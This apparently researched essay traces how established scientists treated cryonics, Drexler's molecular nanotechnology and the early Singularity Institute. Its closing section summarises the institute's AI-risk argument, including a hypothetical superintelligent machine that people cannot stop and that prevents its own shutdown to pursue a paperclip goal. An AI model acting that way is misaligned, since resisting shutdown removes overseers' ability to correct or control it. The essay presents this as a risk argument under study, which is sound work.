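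The blogger ciphergoth (2010) collected the successive drafts of the policy from Alcor's website in *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics*. In the September 1981 version, Meryman wrote that nobody could learn anything from freezing a corpse, and that taking tens of thousands of dollars for it "borders more on fraud than either faith or science". Another draft put the chance of revival at zero. In March 1982 David Pegg, who worked on preserving organs, changed this to "infinitesimally low" but kept the word "fraud".

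By then, Meryman had begun to worry that his drafts would cause controversy. According to a leaked agenda that Cryonics (1982) printed, he suggested drawing "a clear line between what is science" and what was only a mortuary practice, and therefore outside the Society's concern. This is boundary work in Gieryn's sense, and Meryman was unusually open about choosing the line for its effect. The Society's final statement called cadaver freezing "an act of faith, not science" and did not mention fraud.

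Cryonicists credited the softer wording to Darwin's legal threats. Darwin cites in particular his letter to Meryman of 21 April 1982. But the letter of that date printed in Cryonics contains no threat to sue and no complaint about the word "fraud", though its closing promise to pursue the matter "to completion" might have worried a lawyer. Darwin may also have sent other letters.

In July 1982 Meryman tried to pass the new bylaws at a meeting in Houston that lacked a quorum. Jerry Leaf, a cryonicist who belonged to the Society and worked at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected, and the Society held a postal ballot instead. *Cryonics* reported that 93 per cent backed the policy statement and 92 per cent the bylaws. About 46 per cent of the 395 members voted, or roughly 180 people, and fewer than 15 of them opposed the statement. Darwin conceded that the leaders had not imposed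 the ban on an unwilling membership.

The bylaw took effect on 15 September 1982 and did not ban anyone automatically. Under the Society for Cryobiology's *Bylaws* (1995), which kept the same clause, the governors "may" refuse or expel people by a two-thirds vote, on grounds that include any practice of freezing the dead "in anticipation of their reanimation". Darwin lists the Society's offences at length but does not name anyone it expelled. He was right that the rule existed, though, and the Society's vice-president was wrong to deny it on American television in 1989.

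### From the refused abstracts to the 2018 statement

Leaf and his colleagues presented two studies at the Society's 1985 meeting in Madison, Wisconsin. They had replaced dogs' blood with an artificial solution and cooled the animals deeply without freezing them, a technique that might be useful in surgery. The Society normally published the abstracts of such talks in its journal. Two of its officers defended the work, and the researchers even agreed to leave out their institution and funding source.

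The governors still voted, by ten votes with one abstention, to tell the editor not to publish. According to the minutes that Darwin quotes, their reason was harm to the Society. The vice-president later said on television that reviewers had found the work was not genuine science. If Darwin quotes the minutes accurately, the vice-president was wrong about this too. The abstracts were not about cryonics and had already passed the selection for the meeting, so the decision is fairly strong evidence that the board judged research by who had done it.

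Peter Mazur, a governor and a leading expert on how cells freeze, explained the board's thinking to its lawyer about a year later. He wrote that association with "body-freezers" would damage a legitimate field and its members' careers, and that some younger members were talking about leaving. He also objected that cryonics had no scientific validity, attracted bad publicity and charged its clients money.

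Mazur then sorted the body-freezers into categories. Some were publicly known cryonicists who wanted to present work on body-freezing. Others were publicly known but did scientifically adequate work, and he found these the hardest to deal with. He was little concerned about people who kept their belief in cryonics private and otherwise behaved as genuine cryobiologists. So the Society could tolerate cryonicists who did good work only if they kept quiet about cryonics.

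The clause about freezing the dead lasted 35 years. Alcor (2018) reports that the Society dropped it from bylaws dated 20 December 2017 and announced the change the next month. The governors kept their general power to expel people for misrepresenting cryobiology. In September 2018 the Society issued a new statement calling the storage of a body or brain for later revival "an act of speculation or hope, not science" and outside the Society's purview. "Hope" is politer than "faith", but the Society still separates science from what people choose to do with their dead, as Meryman did.

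### The cryobiologists' case

Nobody has revived a frozen person, or any mammal after storage at the temperatures that cryonicists use. In 1981 Meryman wrote that there was no confirmed case of anyone freezing and recovering an intact animal organ. *Cryopreservation of Animals and Cryonics*, a scholarly review from 2022, notes that different tissues need different methods of preservation, whereas cryonicists put the whole body through one procedure. To revive a patient, doctors would also have to repair the damage from freezing, toxic chemicals and lack of oxygen, and cure whatever the patient died of.

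Darwin replied to Meryman that cryonics is an experiment, because a researcher who freezes a kidney doesn't know the outcome either. But the kidney researcher finds out within days and can change the method, while a cryonicist may have to wait centuries and learns little in the meantime about whether the method works. Darwin's comparison with trying to resuscitate a stranger is better because it gives patients a reason to gamble on cryonics, though it doesn't justify scientists calling it research.

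Its finances made cryonics look like a worse gamble. In 1982 Alcor required at least $100,000 to preserve a whole body, or $35,000 for the head. Alcor also had to stay solvent indefinitely. It disclosed that in 2012 it had 581 members whose funding fell short of the current price by a total of $28.7 million. If they had all needed freezing at once, Alcor would have ceased to exist. By 2018 it had cut the gap to $8.4 million.

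The worst failure happened at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles. Robert Nelson, a former television repairman who led the Cryonics Society of California, kept bodies in a cemetery vault there in the 1970s. The money ran out and nine of them thawed, while some relatives believed they were still frozen. The relatives found out in 1979, sued, and won damages in 1981. Meryman wrote his first drafts that year, so the case may have done at least as much as the talk in St Louis to harden opinion, though Darwin's history of the conflict never mentions it.

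Cryobiologists also suffered because the public confused their field with cryonics. Darwin admits that people often rang the Society for Cryobiology to ask about cryonics, and Pegg complained that journalists ignored his research in favour of the "cadaver freezers". In 2026 Nautilus' *Can the Brain Survive Cryonic Sleep* still defined cryonics as the science of preserving biological tissue at low temperatures, which is a fair definition of cryobiology.

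Some of the experts' public arguments were poor. On Australian television in 1990, Alan Trounson, an authority on freezing embryos, told Darwin that ice would form inside a cryonics patient's cells and destroy them. According to figures Mazur had already published, ice forms inside embryo cells if they cool faster than about 3 °C a minute. Cryonics patients cooled about fifty times more slowly, at about 0.06 °C a minute, and at that rate the water leaves the cells and freezes outside them. Trounson was therefore probably wrong about the mechanism, but ice between the cells also damages a brain, as does the delay after death.

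The two sides fundamentally disagreed about whether repair was possible. When Darwin said in Madison that cryonicists were counting on molecular-scale engineering, a cryobiologist shouted that this was science fiction and would never happen. Nobody in the room had the expertise to settle the question. Muehlhauser's comparison of cryonics with molecular nanotechnology is apt partly because cryonicists were relying on nanotechnology to make cryonics work.

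### Careers, recruits and grants

Qualified people faced the penalty as well as outsiders. Darwin describes a well-known researcher on organ preservation whose supervisor, an officer of the Society, threatened in 1981 to dismiss him for his links with cryonicists. The supervisor also warned that he would never get another grant from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, if those links became public. The researcher already wore his cryonics identity bracelet on his ankle to hide it from colleagues.

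Darwin doesn't name him, so nobody can confirm the story, and a supervisor's warning doesn't show what the grant reviewers would have done. But Mazur's letter confirms that the governors knew some of their colleagues were privately cryonicists. Karow's experience is better evidence because he was named and described it himself, though only he and the board could have known why he didn't get the editorial post.

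The number of people who stayed away altogether is harder to estimate. Darwin claims that bright young cryonicists chose other careers because they expected trouble, but in 1982 he had told Meryman that several outstanding cryobiologists entered the field only because of cryonics. Jobs in organ preservation were also scarce for other reasons. Britain's Medical Research Council stopped funding Pegg's unit around 1991, although Pegg was a critic of cryonics.

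The Society's drafts never mention Ettinger or his qualifications. Its members objected to freezing people, and applied the same rule to Leaf at a university as to Darwin outside one. Darwin compares cryonicists to patients paralysed by spinal injuries, who in the 1970s raised money for research that most doctors thought hopeless and found scientists glad to take it. He acknowledges that those patients, unlike cryonicists, were not acting on the cure before it existed. Several cryobiologists told cryonicists that they would have no quarrel with them if they stopped freezing people and paid for research instead. A professor of medicine who had started freezing patients in 1964 would probably have met much the same objection.

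### The brain preservation prize and MIT

Later researchers found a way to test part of the cryonicists' claim without reviving anybody. Assuming that memory depends on the physical connections between brain cells, they could preserve an animal's brain and check with an electron microscope whether the connections were intact. The Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit, offered a prize for keeping these connections intact in a large mammal's brain. In March 2018 it gave the prize to Robert McIntyre and the company 21st Century Medicine for preserving a pig's brain.

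Their method starts with glutaraldehyde, a chemical that locks proteins in place, and then adds antifreeze and cools the brain. It preserves structure very well but kills the tissue, so revival would mean either rebuilding the brain or copying its information into a computer. McIntyre and Gregory Fahy, one of the two officers who had defended Leaf's abstracts, published the method in 2015 in the Society's journal, *Cryobiology*, while the bylaw against cryonics was still in force. *Cryonics* (2018), by then Alcor's magazine, reported that many people wanted to know whether Alcor would adopt the method.

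McIntyre had also founded a company, Nectome, which hoped to use the method on terminally ill people and took deposits from prospective customers. The procedure had to begin while they were alive and would have killed them. Edward Boyden, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was working with Nectome under a federal grant. After press reports about the company's plans, MIT ended the arrangement in April 2018, explaining that neuroscientists did not know whether any method preserves everything that memory requires. That was also true when the collaboration began, so the publicity and the plan to sell the procedure probably mattered more than the stated reason.

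### The 2026 mouse study

The glutaraldehyde method cannot show whether a preserved brain would work again. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) tested whether the mouse hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for memory, would work again after vitrification. Vitrification means cooling tissue with so much antifreeze that the water turns to glass instead of forming ice crystals. Cryonicists did not invent the technique. Harold Meryman co-wrote a 1984 paper that proposed it for preserving organs.

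The team cut slices 0.35 millimetres thick from the brains of adult mice and soaked them in increasing concentrations of antifreeze. They needed enough to prevent ice from forming, but not so much that it poisoned the cells. They saw no ice at a concentration of 59 per cent. At 65 per cent, the tissue afterwards used only about half the normal amount of oxygen. They cooled the slices at roughly 130 °C a second, stored them for between ten minutes and a week, and rewarmed them at roughly 80 °C a second.

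The vitrified slices used about 76 per cent as much oxygen as fresh ones. Slices treated with the antifreeze but never cooled below −10 °C used 78 per cent, so nearly all the loss came from the antifreeze rather than the cold. Under the microscope, the connections between cells looked normal. Cells in one region fired less readily than before, but signals passed between cells again.

The researchers also found that rapid stimulation strengthened the tissue's connections, a process that neuroscientists think underlies learning. In the main pathway the response measured 138 per cent in vitrified slices and 158 per cent in fresh ones. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07), but with only seven or eight slices in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real loss.

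Whole brains were harder because, when the team pumped antifreeze through the blood vessels, water left the brain faster than antifreeze entered it. With gradual loading, the brains shrank to less than 45 per cent of their normal mass and did not recover. Alternating full-strength antifreeze with a weaker solution kept them at about 70 per cent on average. The team vitrified the brains inside the skull, stored them for up to eight days, rewarmed them and cut slices for testing. Only one attempt in three produced usable tissue. In those slices the connections strengthened as much as in fresh ones, though German and colleagues warn that choosing only samples that showed electrical activity may have made the results look better than they should.

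The study did not revive any mice or test whether a particular memory had survived. Slices die within 10 to 15 hours anyway, so it could not look for slower damage. The rapid cooling works only on small pieces of tissue, and a human brain is about 3,000 times heavier than a mouse's. The mice were also healthy, while cryonics patients are old or ill and have usually gone without oxygen for some time. The paper therefore concludes that its results have limited implications for cryonics.

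However, they cite Alcor's manual and one of its case reports when they caution against maximizing the brain's dehydration, which amounts to technical criticism of what cryonicists do. In 1985, by contrast, the Society's governors refused to print cryonicists' abstracts about dogs. FAU's announcement, *Extremely deep-frozen region of brain can process electrical learning stimuli again*, presents the method mainly as a way to store brain tissue from surgery for drug tests. It adds that Alexander German, the first author, hopes one day to put whole organisms into suspended animation, including people with incurable diseases.

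### The 2026 survey of physicians

In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) surveyed 334 American doctors through a website that pays doctors to complete questionnaires. They asked the doctors to imagine a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, whose brain scans and biopsies showed intact structure down to the connections between cells. Under these conditions, the doctors gave a median estimate of 25.5 per cent for the chance that enough of the patient's memory and personality remained for revival to be possible, even in the distant future.

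The figure therefore holds only if much of what critics doubt is true. If only half of real patients had brains in that condition, the estimate for an average patient would drop to about 13 per cent, and someone would still have to invent a way to revive patients. Asked directly, 28 per cent of the doctors said it was plausible that preservation could allow revival, and 47 per cent said it was implausible.

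The doctors were more sympathetic to the patients than to cryonics itself. About 71 per cent would allow a dying patient to have a drug that prevents blood clots, purely to improve the preservation, and 58 per cent agreed that helping such a patient could be part of compassionate care. A doctor can support these patients while doubting that cryonics works, as many do with harmless treatments they don't believe in.

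Emil Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, a Swiss cryonics organisation, and Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, of Monash University, has written a book arguing that we should abolish death. These interests do not invalidate the answers, and the authors published the full questionnaire. But the interests may help explain why the paper compares 25.5 per cent with survival rates after emergency resuscitation, which doctors measure by counting survivors.

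### Cryonics or the preservation of tissue

Scientists now treat preserving brain tissue as ordinary research. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification*, for instance, describes storing small clumps of laboratory-grown human brain tissue so that researchers can ship them to one another. Other teams have vitrified rat kidneys and transplanted them successfully. These researchers don't need to believe that anyone will revive the dead, and a department that hires them has not endorsed cryonics.

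Cryonics itself has gained less. It has some credentialed allies, and Biostasis' *Scientists’ Open Letter on Cryonics* calls it a legitimate, science-based endeavour. But the signatories speak only for themselves, and signing takes much less effort than running an experiment. Recruitment has been slow too. CMAJ's *Spending eternity in liquid nitrogen* (2012) quoted a member of the Cryonics Society of Canada who saw no evidence that cryonics had a strong chance of working, and others interviewed thought this was why so few people joined.

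The mouse study weakens one old objection, that a brain could never start working again after all its activity had stopped at such temperatures. It leaves open whether a human brain keeps what matters after an ordinary death, an hour or more without oxygen, and the procedures Alcor uses. Researchers could start on that question now by repeating the experiment with animals that had been dead for an hour. A good result would help cryonics much more than another survey would, and its customers ought to know about a bad one.

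## Eric Drexler and molecular nanotechnology

Eric Drexler (born 1955) is an American engineer who proposed that very small machines could build almost anything by putting molecules exactly where they were needed. He published the idea in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981 and earned a doctorate from MIT ten years later, so he had much better credentials than Ettinger. But he reached most readers through a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986). In 2003 Congress authorised $3.7 billion for nanotechnology but earmarked none of it for his proposal.

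### From proteins to assemblers

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients in a liquid, where the ingredients collide at random. Living cells control the process more closely. Their ribosomes, which are molecular machines, follow instructions copied from DNA to join amino acids in the right order to make a protein. The chain then folds into a shape that determines what the protein can do.

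Drexler (1981), then at MIT's Space Systems Laboratory, argued in *Molecular engineering* that people who learned to design proteins could use them to make molecular machinery. Biochemists would soon be able to make almost any chain of amino acids, but they didn't know which chains would fold into useful shapes. Drexler thought this was less of an obstacle than it seemed. Predicting how a natural protein folds was very hard, but an engineer only had to find some chains that folded predictably.

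The first protein machines would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to a chosen point on a surface, so that it reacted only there. By repeating this step, they could build tougher machines that worked without water and were as hard as diamond. Drexler called these later machines assemblers. The Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* quotes his claim that they would bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern". He also expected them to be extremely productive, because a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often.

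### Runaway replicators

An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler. In a talk to a life-extension festival, Drexler (1985), in *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, said that a single one could turn into a ton of them in about a day. Suppose that each contains a billion carbon atoms and so weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms. A tonne is then about 5 × 10¹⁹ assemblers, and the number of doublings needed is

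log₂(5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 65

Sixty-five doublings in a day is one every 22 minutes, about as fast as some bacteria divide. Another 40 doublings would take 15 hours and multiply the tonne by a trillion, giving roughly the dry mass of all life on Earth. Energy and raw materials would run short before then, but growth this fast is why Drexler feared an accident that nobody could stop in time.

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that tough artificial bacteria could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as "grey goo". Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher and ally of Drexler's, quotes the warning in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*. Drexler still thought the United States and its allies had to pursue the research vigorously, because somebody would eventually build the machines.

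He later regretted the phrase. According to King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, he said in 2004 that the fears were interfering with research and that researchers resented them. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported that he published a paper in June of that year arguing that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, and that a desktop factory with fixed machinery could do the work. By then the public had been hearing about grey goo for 18 years.

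### Going to the public, and to cryonicists

Drexler had some distinguished supporters. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence and a professor at MIT, wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation* and later supervised Drexler's doctorate. Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for the technology. In 1992 Drexler testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore, who was enthusiastic. Some people, however, considered Drexler crazy when they first heard his scheme, according to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*.

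Drexler's detailed technical analysis, *Nanosystems*, grew out of his doctoral thesis and came out in 1992, six years after his popular book. His doctorate was in molecular nanotechnology, a subject he had largely created, so it could not reassure chemists about his chemistry the way a chemistry doctorate would have.

Drexler also had close ties to cryonics. He told the 1985 festival that molecular machines could carry computers into a damaged cell and repair it. In his design, sliding rods about 0.3 nanometres thick would replace wires 3 micrometres wide. This would make the parts 10,000 times thinner and a trillion times smaller in volume, so about a thousand Apple Macintosh processors would fit inside a bacterium.

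He recommended nanotechnology to the audience as an "indirect approach" to selling cryonics. People who resisted talk of escaping death might become interested in molecular machines first and then see that life extension followed. Cryonicists took up the argument, and Wowk (1988) used it in *Cell Repair Technology* to claim that future medicine could reverse even severe freezing damage. Freitas and Ralph Merkle, another leading nanotechnology researcher, became members of Alcor (Cryonics, 2008).

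A chemist who read the 1985 talk might have suspected that Drexler's reasoning started from a wish to live forever. He denied this, saying he had started by asking what engineers could build. His best-known critic never raised cryonics in their published letters, so there is little direct evidence that cryonics lost him support.

### The exchange with Richard Smalley

Drexler's critic Richard Smalley, of Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. He was also a leading campaigner for a national nanotechnology programme. In September 2001 he published "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots" in *Scientific American*. According to its introductory line, the answer to how soon we would see Drexler's robots was "never".

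Smalley had two objections. He argued that five to fifteen atoms move together in an ordinary chemical reaction, within a space about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. Controlling them all would take many manipulators, and these "fat fingers" would not fit. His second objection was that the fingers would be sticky, because an atom would often cling to the manipulator carrying it and the machine could not release it in the right place.

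Drexler replied in an open letter, which Baum (2003) published with three further letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, in the American Chemical Society's trade magazine. Drexler called the fingers a straw man, saying that he had always proposed to position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and need no separate fingers. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes don't need fingers either.

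Smalley wrote that if assemblers worked like enzymes, they would need water and could never make steel or a silicon crystal. If they worked without water, he argued, Drexler was relying on chemistry that had eluded everybody for centuries. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that conveyors and positioning arms would bring molecules together at the right angle and keep them away from anything else they might react with.

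In the last letter, Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work. He also told Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children," after describing essays he had read by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating robots were possible.

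### What each of them established

Smalley did not show that assemblers are impossible. He gave a good reason to think that no machine could grip every atom in a reaction separately, but Drexler had not proposed such a machine. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, added that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other. Experimenters had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose tip can move single atoms. Smalley's claim about water was also too strong. In the 1980s, the MIT chemist Alexander Klibanov had found that some enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water.

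Smalley's point about the short list of reactions was much better. A factory needs hundreds of reliable steps, including those that make its own parts, and Drexler had calculations rather than the experiments Smalley wanted. Drexler replied that his analysis had survived a decade of scrutiny, but that proves little unless many chemists had examined it closely. The New Atlantis similarly wrote that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him, but this doesn't mean that anyone had confirmed his claims.

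Freitas and Merkle made a fair point that one working design would prove feasibility, while proving impossibility would require ruling out every design. But a funding agency can reasonably turn down a project without proving it impossible. Freitas and Merkle also suggested, by analogy with the 45 years between the first hand-operated and first automatic replicating machines, that a molecular assembler or factory might arrive between 2015 and 2019, but nobody built one in that period.

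Smalley, an eminent chemist, wrote that reading Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own journey into nanotechnology. He went on to support the field but rejected the assemblers Drexler had proposed.

### The federal programme

In 1991 the National Science Foundation started its first programme devoted to nanoscale research, with about $6 million. The government set up the much larger National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, according to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). President Bush signed the Act authorising the $3.7 billion on 3 December 2003, two days after the letters appeared.

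Some members of Congress thought they were voting for something like Drexler's vision. The New Atlantis' *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution* quotes politicians from both parties who spoke of building things atom by atom, and complains that virtually all the money went elsewhere. Most of it paid for new materials made by extensions of ordinary chemistry.

Two days was far too short for Smalley's letters to change a bill that Congress had already passed. His longer campaign may have mattered more. He feared that talk of runaway machines would frighten the public away from nanotechnology, and calling such machines impossible both protected the programme and corrected what he saw as bad chemistry. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, treat the debate as part of a political struggle over whose research counts as nanotechnology, with consequences for funding and legislation.

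Funders also preferred other projects because chemists and materials scientists could promise results within the few years of a normal grant. Drexler wanted a coordinated engineering effort towards a machine that nobody could yet begin to build, and he had no laboratory where he could demonstrate the first steps. A chemistry professor with the same long-term goal could have asked for money to test a single reaction.

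### The 2006 review

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review in both of his letters. The 2003 Act ordered one, but of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves, as water molecules do when ice forms. The National Research Council committee concluded that this was feasible, since manufacturers already used it, and then chose to examine Drexler's broader proposal as well.

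One difficulty was that errors would accumulate. If a machine misplaced one part in a million, an object of a billion parts would contain about a thousand mistakes. Drexler planned to tolerate some failures by including spare parts, and he expected each step to be as reliable as switching in a computer. The committee acknowledged his technical arguments for low error rates, high speed and efficiency, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would eventually achieve.

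The committee said that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but placed them outside the mainstream of science and engineering because they concerned devices nobody could yet make. It compared his arguments to the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian who analysed rocket travel into space in 1903, and to studies of space elevators. Engineers vindicated Tsiolkovsky within about fifty years, but nobody has built a space elevator, so readers could see the comparison as favourable or unfavourable to Drexler.

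This verdict was more favourable than Smalley's "never". The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory, and the Foresight Institute welcomed the advice in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. The advice was sensible, and experiments were also the best answer to Smalley, but it favoured people who already had laboratories.

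### Protein design and placing atoms

Protein design has developed much as Drexler hoped. In a 1988 note, he already saw substantial progress in designing proteins compared with predicting the structure of natural ones. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington made a protein with a fold unknown in nature, and in 2024 Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design. But most designers want to make medicines, vaccines or enzymes, and few are trying to build assemblers.

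Chemists have also learned to control some reactions at particular sites. The 2006 review describes how, in 2000, Hla and colleagues used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. An Australian team used a similar instrument to place single phosphorus atoms at chosen points in a silicon crystal. In 2013 chemists at the University of Manchester made a small artificial machine that joined amino acids in a set order, far more slowly than a ribosome does. These experiments weaken any claim that positional chemistry is impossible in principle, but they are very far from a machine that can make a wide range of products, let alone a copy of itself.

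Drexler gets most of his credit for ideas and publicity. MIT Technology Review credits him with popularizing the word "nanotechnology", which it traces to the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi, who used it in 1974 for precise machining. The National Research Council cited Drexler's work for the proposal and other people's for the experiments. That division seems fair, because his 1981 paper identified protein design as a promising route and other scientists then had to find out how to do it.

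### Muehlhauser's diagnosis

Muehlhauser suspected that cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had both been held back by early publicity and by their advocates' disparagement of scientists in neighbouring fields. Cryobiologists and chemists were annoyed that speculative ideas got more coverage than their own research, and some wrongly suspected that the publicity had brought in a lot of money. They responded by excluding the advocates, in the cryobiologists' case through their bylaw. The advocates had antagonised the people best able to supply recruits and help the new fields win grants.

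The charge of seeking publicity first only partly fits Drexler, because the 1981 paper appeared five years before *Engines of Creation*. But the paper was short, and he published the full analysis only after the book had made him famous. There is better evidence that Drexler and other advocates of assemblers disparaged established scientists, which was unlikely to attract chemists to the field. In 1985 he told the life-extension audience that protein design had been slow partly because biochemists were "confusing science with engineering". Freitas and Merkle compared organic chemists who commented on assemblers to the explosives expert who assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

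Muehlhauser was rightly unsure whether this hostility slowed either field, because he had studied both quickly. His account of the cryobiologists relied mainly on Darwin, and he had talked to early advocates of nanotechnology but could not publish his notes. He had also faced a similar problem when he directed the Singularity Institute, which may have helped him recognise the pattern or made him too ready to see it.

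His strongest contrast is with bioethics, which outsiders also started. In the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals over medical experiments raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly left alone, and theologians and philosophers took them up. Some doctors were furious, and the surgeon Owen Wangensteen told a Senate hearing that "the fellow who holds the apple can peel it best".

The bioethicists succeeded anyway. Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropists and other funders spent $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s, founding research centres that trained scholars and published a journal. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent required one in medical ethics or bioethics, and bioethicists had already written a textbook they could use.

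According to the historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, the American Medical Association had stopped making authoritative statements on ethics, so courts and officials turned to bioethicists. In Britain and the Netherlands, where doctors faced the same new technologies, medical societies kept control of the subject and bioethicists had much less influence. Drexler had no similar gap to fill, because chemists had never abandoned the question of which molecules can be made. Bioethicists could also do useful work immediately by advising a hospital or a government commission, whereas Drexler needed chemists to help him show that an assembler could exist.

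## The Singularity Institute before 2014

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is a self-taught American writer and AI researcher who did not attend high school or college. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Unlike Drexler, who had a doctorate to show sceptical chemists, Yudkowsky had no qualification that computer scientists would recognise. By 2013 the institute was raising more than a million dollars a year, but few computer scientists publicly supported it.

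The "singularity" is the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and the future becomes very hard to predict. The founders at first hoped to build a machine smarter than humans as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky soon decided that such a machine would probably be a disaster unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals, and working that out became the institute's purpose. The institute adopted its current name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013, according to the EA Forum.

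Eminent people had given similar warnings decades earlier. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in *Science* in 1960 that people should make sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want, because they may not be able to interfere once it starts. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that people would need such a machine to be docile.

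Neither warning started a field. Computers could do very little at the time, so researchers had nothing to experiment on, and neither man made the subject his main work. The subject's neglect before 2000 therefore can't be blamed on a lack of standing among its advocates.

### The argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the institute's argument in 2012 roughly as follows:

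1. Within 20 to 100 years, somebody may build a machine far more intelligent than people in every relevant way.
2. The machine will probably have a goal, and will choose whatever actions best achieve it.
3. It will be so powerful that people cannot stop it.
4. The things people value are a tiny part of everything a machine could aim at, so a goal chosen without great care will leave them out.
5. Somebody therefore has to work out how to specify a safe goal before anyone switches the machine on.

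Yudkowsky called a machine with a safe goal "Friendly AI". Most researchers now use the term "value alignment problem" for the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people intend or value.

The fourth step is the assumption that a very intelligent machine would not work out for itself that it ought to be kind. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that it can serve almost any end. His standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It doesn't hate anybody, but people are made of atoms it could use. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since being switched off would mean fewer paperclips.

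The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) replied to a list of these premises that Yudkowsky had sent him. He agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the rest of the first premise so "jargony" that he didn't know whether he agreed with it. Yudkowsky had developed his vocabulary largely outside universities, and even an interested professor could find it hard to understand.

Nobody could test Yudkowsky's ideas about Friendly AI in the 2000s, because there was no machine on which to try out a Friendly goal. His standing was therefore likely to matter more than that of DeHaven, whose critics could check his claims by measuring a dent.

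### Essays, summits and fan fiction

The institute recruited mainly through the internet. In 2009 Yudkowsky finished the Sequences, a long series of essays about how to reason well. That year the institute founded LessWrong, a website where readers discussed the essays and wrote their own. Most of this writing was about rationality rather than AI. In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction in which Harry investigates magic scientifically. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's director in 2011, called it surprisingly good at catching the attention of mathematicians and computer scientists.

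From 2006 the institute also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which it founded with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, an investor who had co-founded PayPal. The philosopher David Chalmers attended the Summit and later wrote an academic paper on the singularity. From 2009 graduate and undergraduate students lived and worked with the staff on a fellowship, and some of them presented papers at conferences on computing and philosophy.

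The fellows programme was a cheap way to find people. Some fellows received room and board and $1,500 a month, and others received only room and board. Staff told Karnofsky (2011) in an interview that the programme cost about $15,000 a month and had almost paid for itself in donations. Frickel and Gross would expect a movement without allies in university departments to need its own meeting places, and the institute had set up several.

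The Singularity Institute mostly attracted people who already liked unusual ideas about the future. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, which is sympathetic to the field, describes AI safety as having begun as "the hobbyhorse of a few weird transhumanists" (people who want to use technology to overcome human limits). Some supporters were also involved in cryonics. For example, a LessWrong reader who examined the institute's tax filings in *SIAI* (2011) and decided to donate was already a member of Alcor, a cryonics organization.

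The same style put other people off. Karnofsky recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that many of the people with whom he discussed the institute's ideas found them "wacky" and "silly". After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got the impression that most AI researchers were uninterested and that some avoided the subject for fear of seeming unserious. Even a regular LessWrong reader complained, in the discussion under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, that the institute's staff "smell totally unlike scientists and quite like philosophers".

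Muehlhauser admitted in 2012 that the subject reminded people of science fiction and apocalyptic religion, and said that the institute had a bad reputation which a new organisation would not have. This is better evidence of a recruitment penalty than an outsider's complaint, because he was trying to raise money at the time. But he didn't name anyone who had stayed away, or say how much of the bad reputation came from Yudkowsky's background rather than from the subject or the institute's conduct. The institute's case has no equivalent of Armand Karow, who told Darwin what he had lost through his link with cryonics.

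### Who paid

From 2002 to 2005 the institute was so small that it paid Yudkowsky through research grants instead of a salary. Its income grew from 2006, when it began to attract large donors. In 2007 three people gave a total of $323,000: Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. The LessWrong reader who went through the accounts had expected to find many small donors instead.

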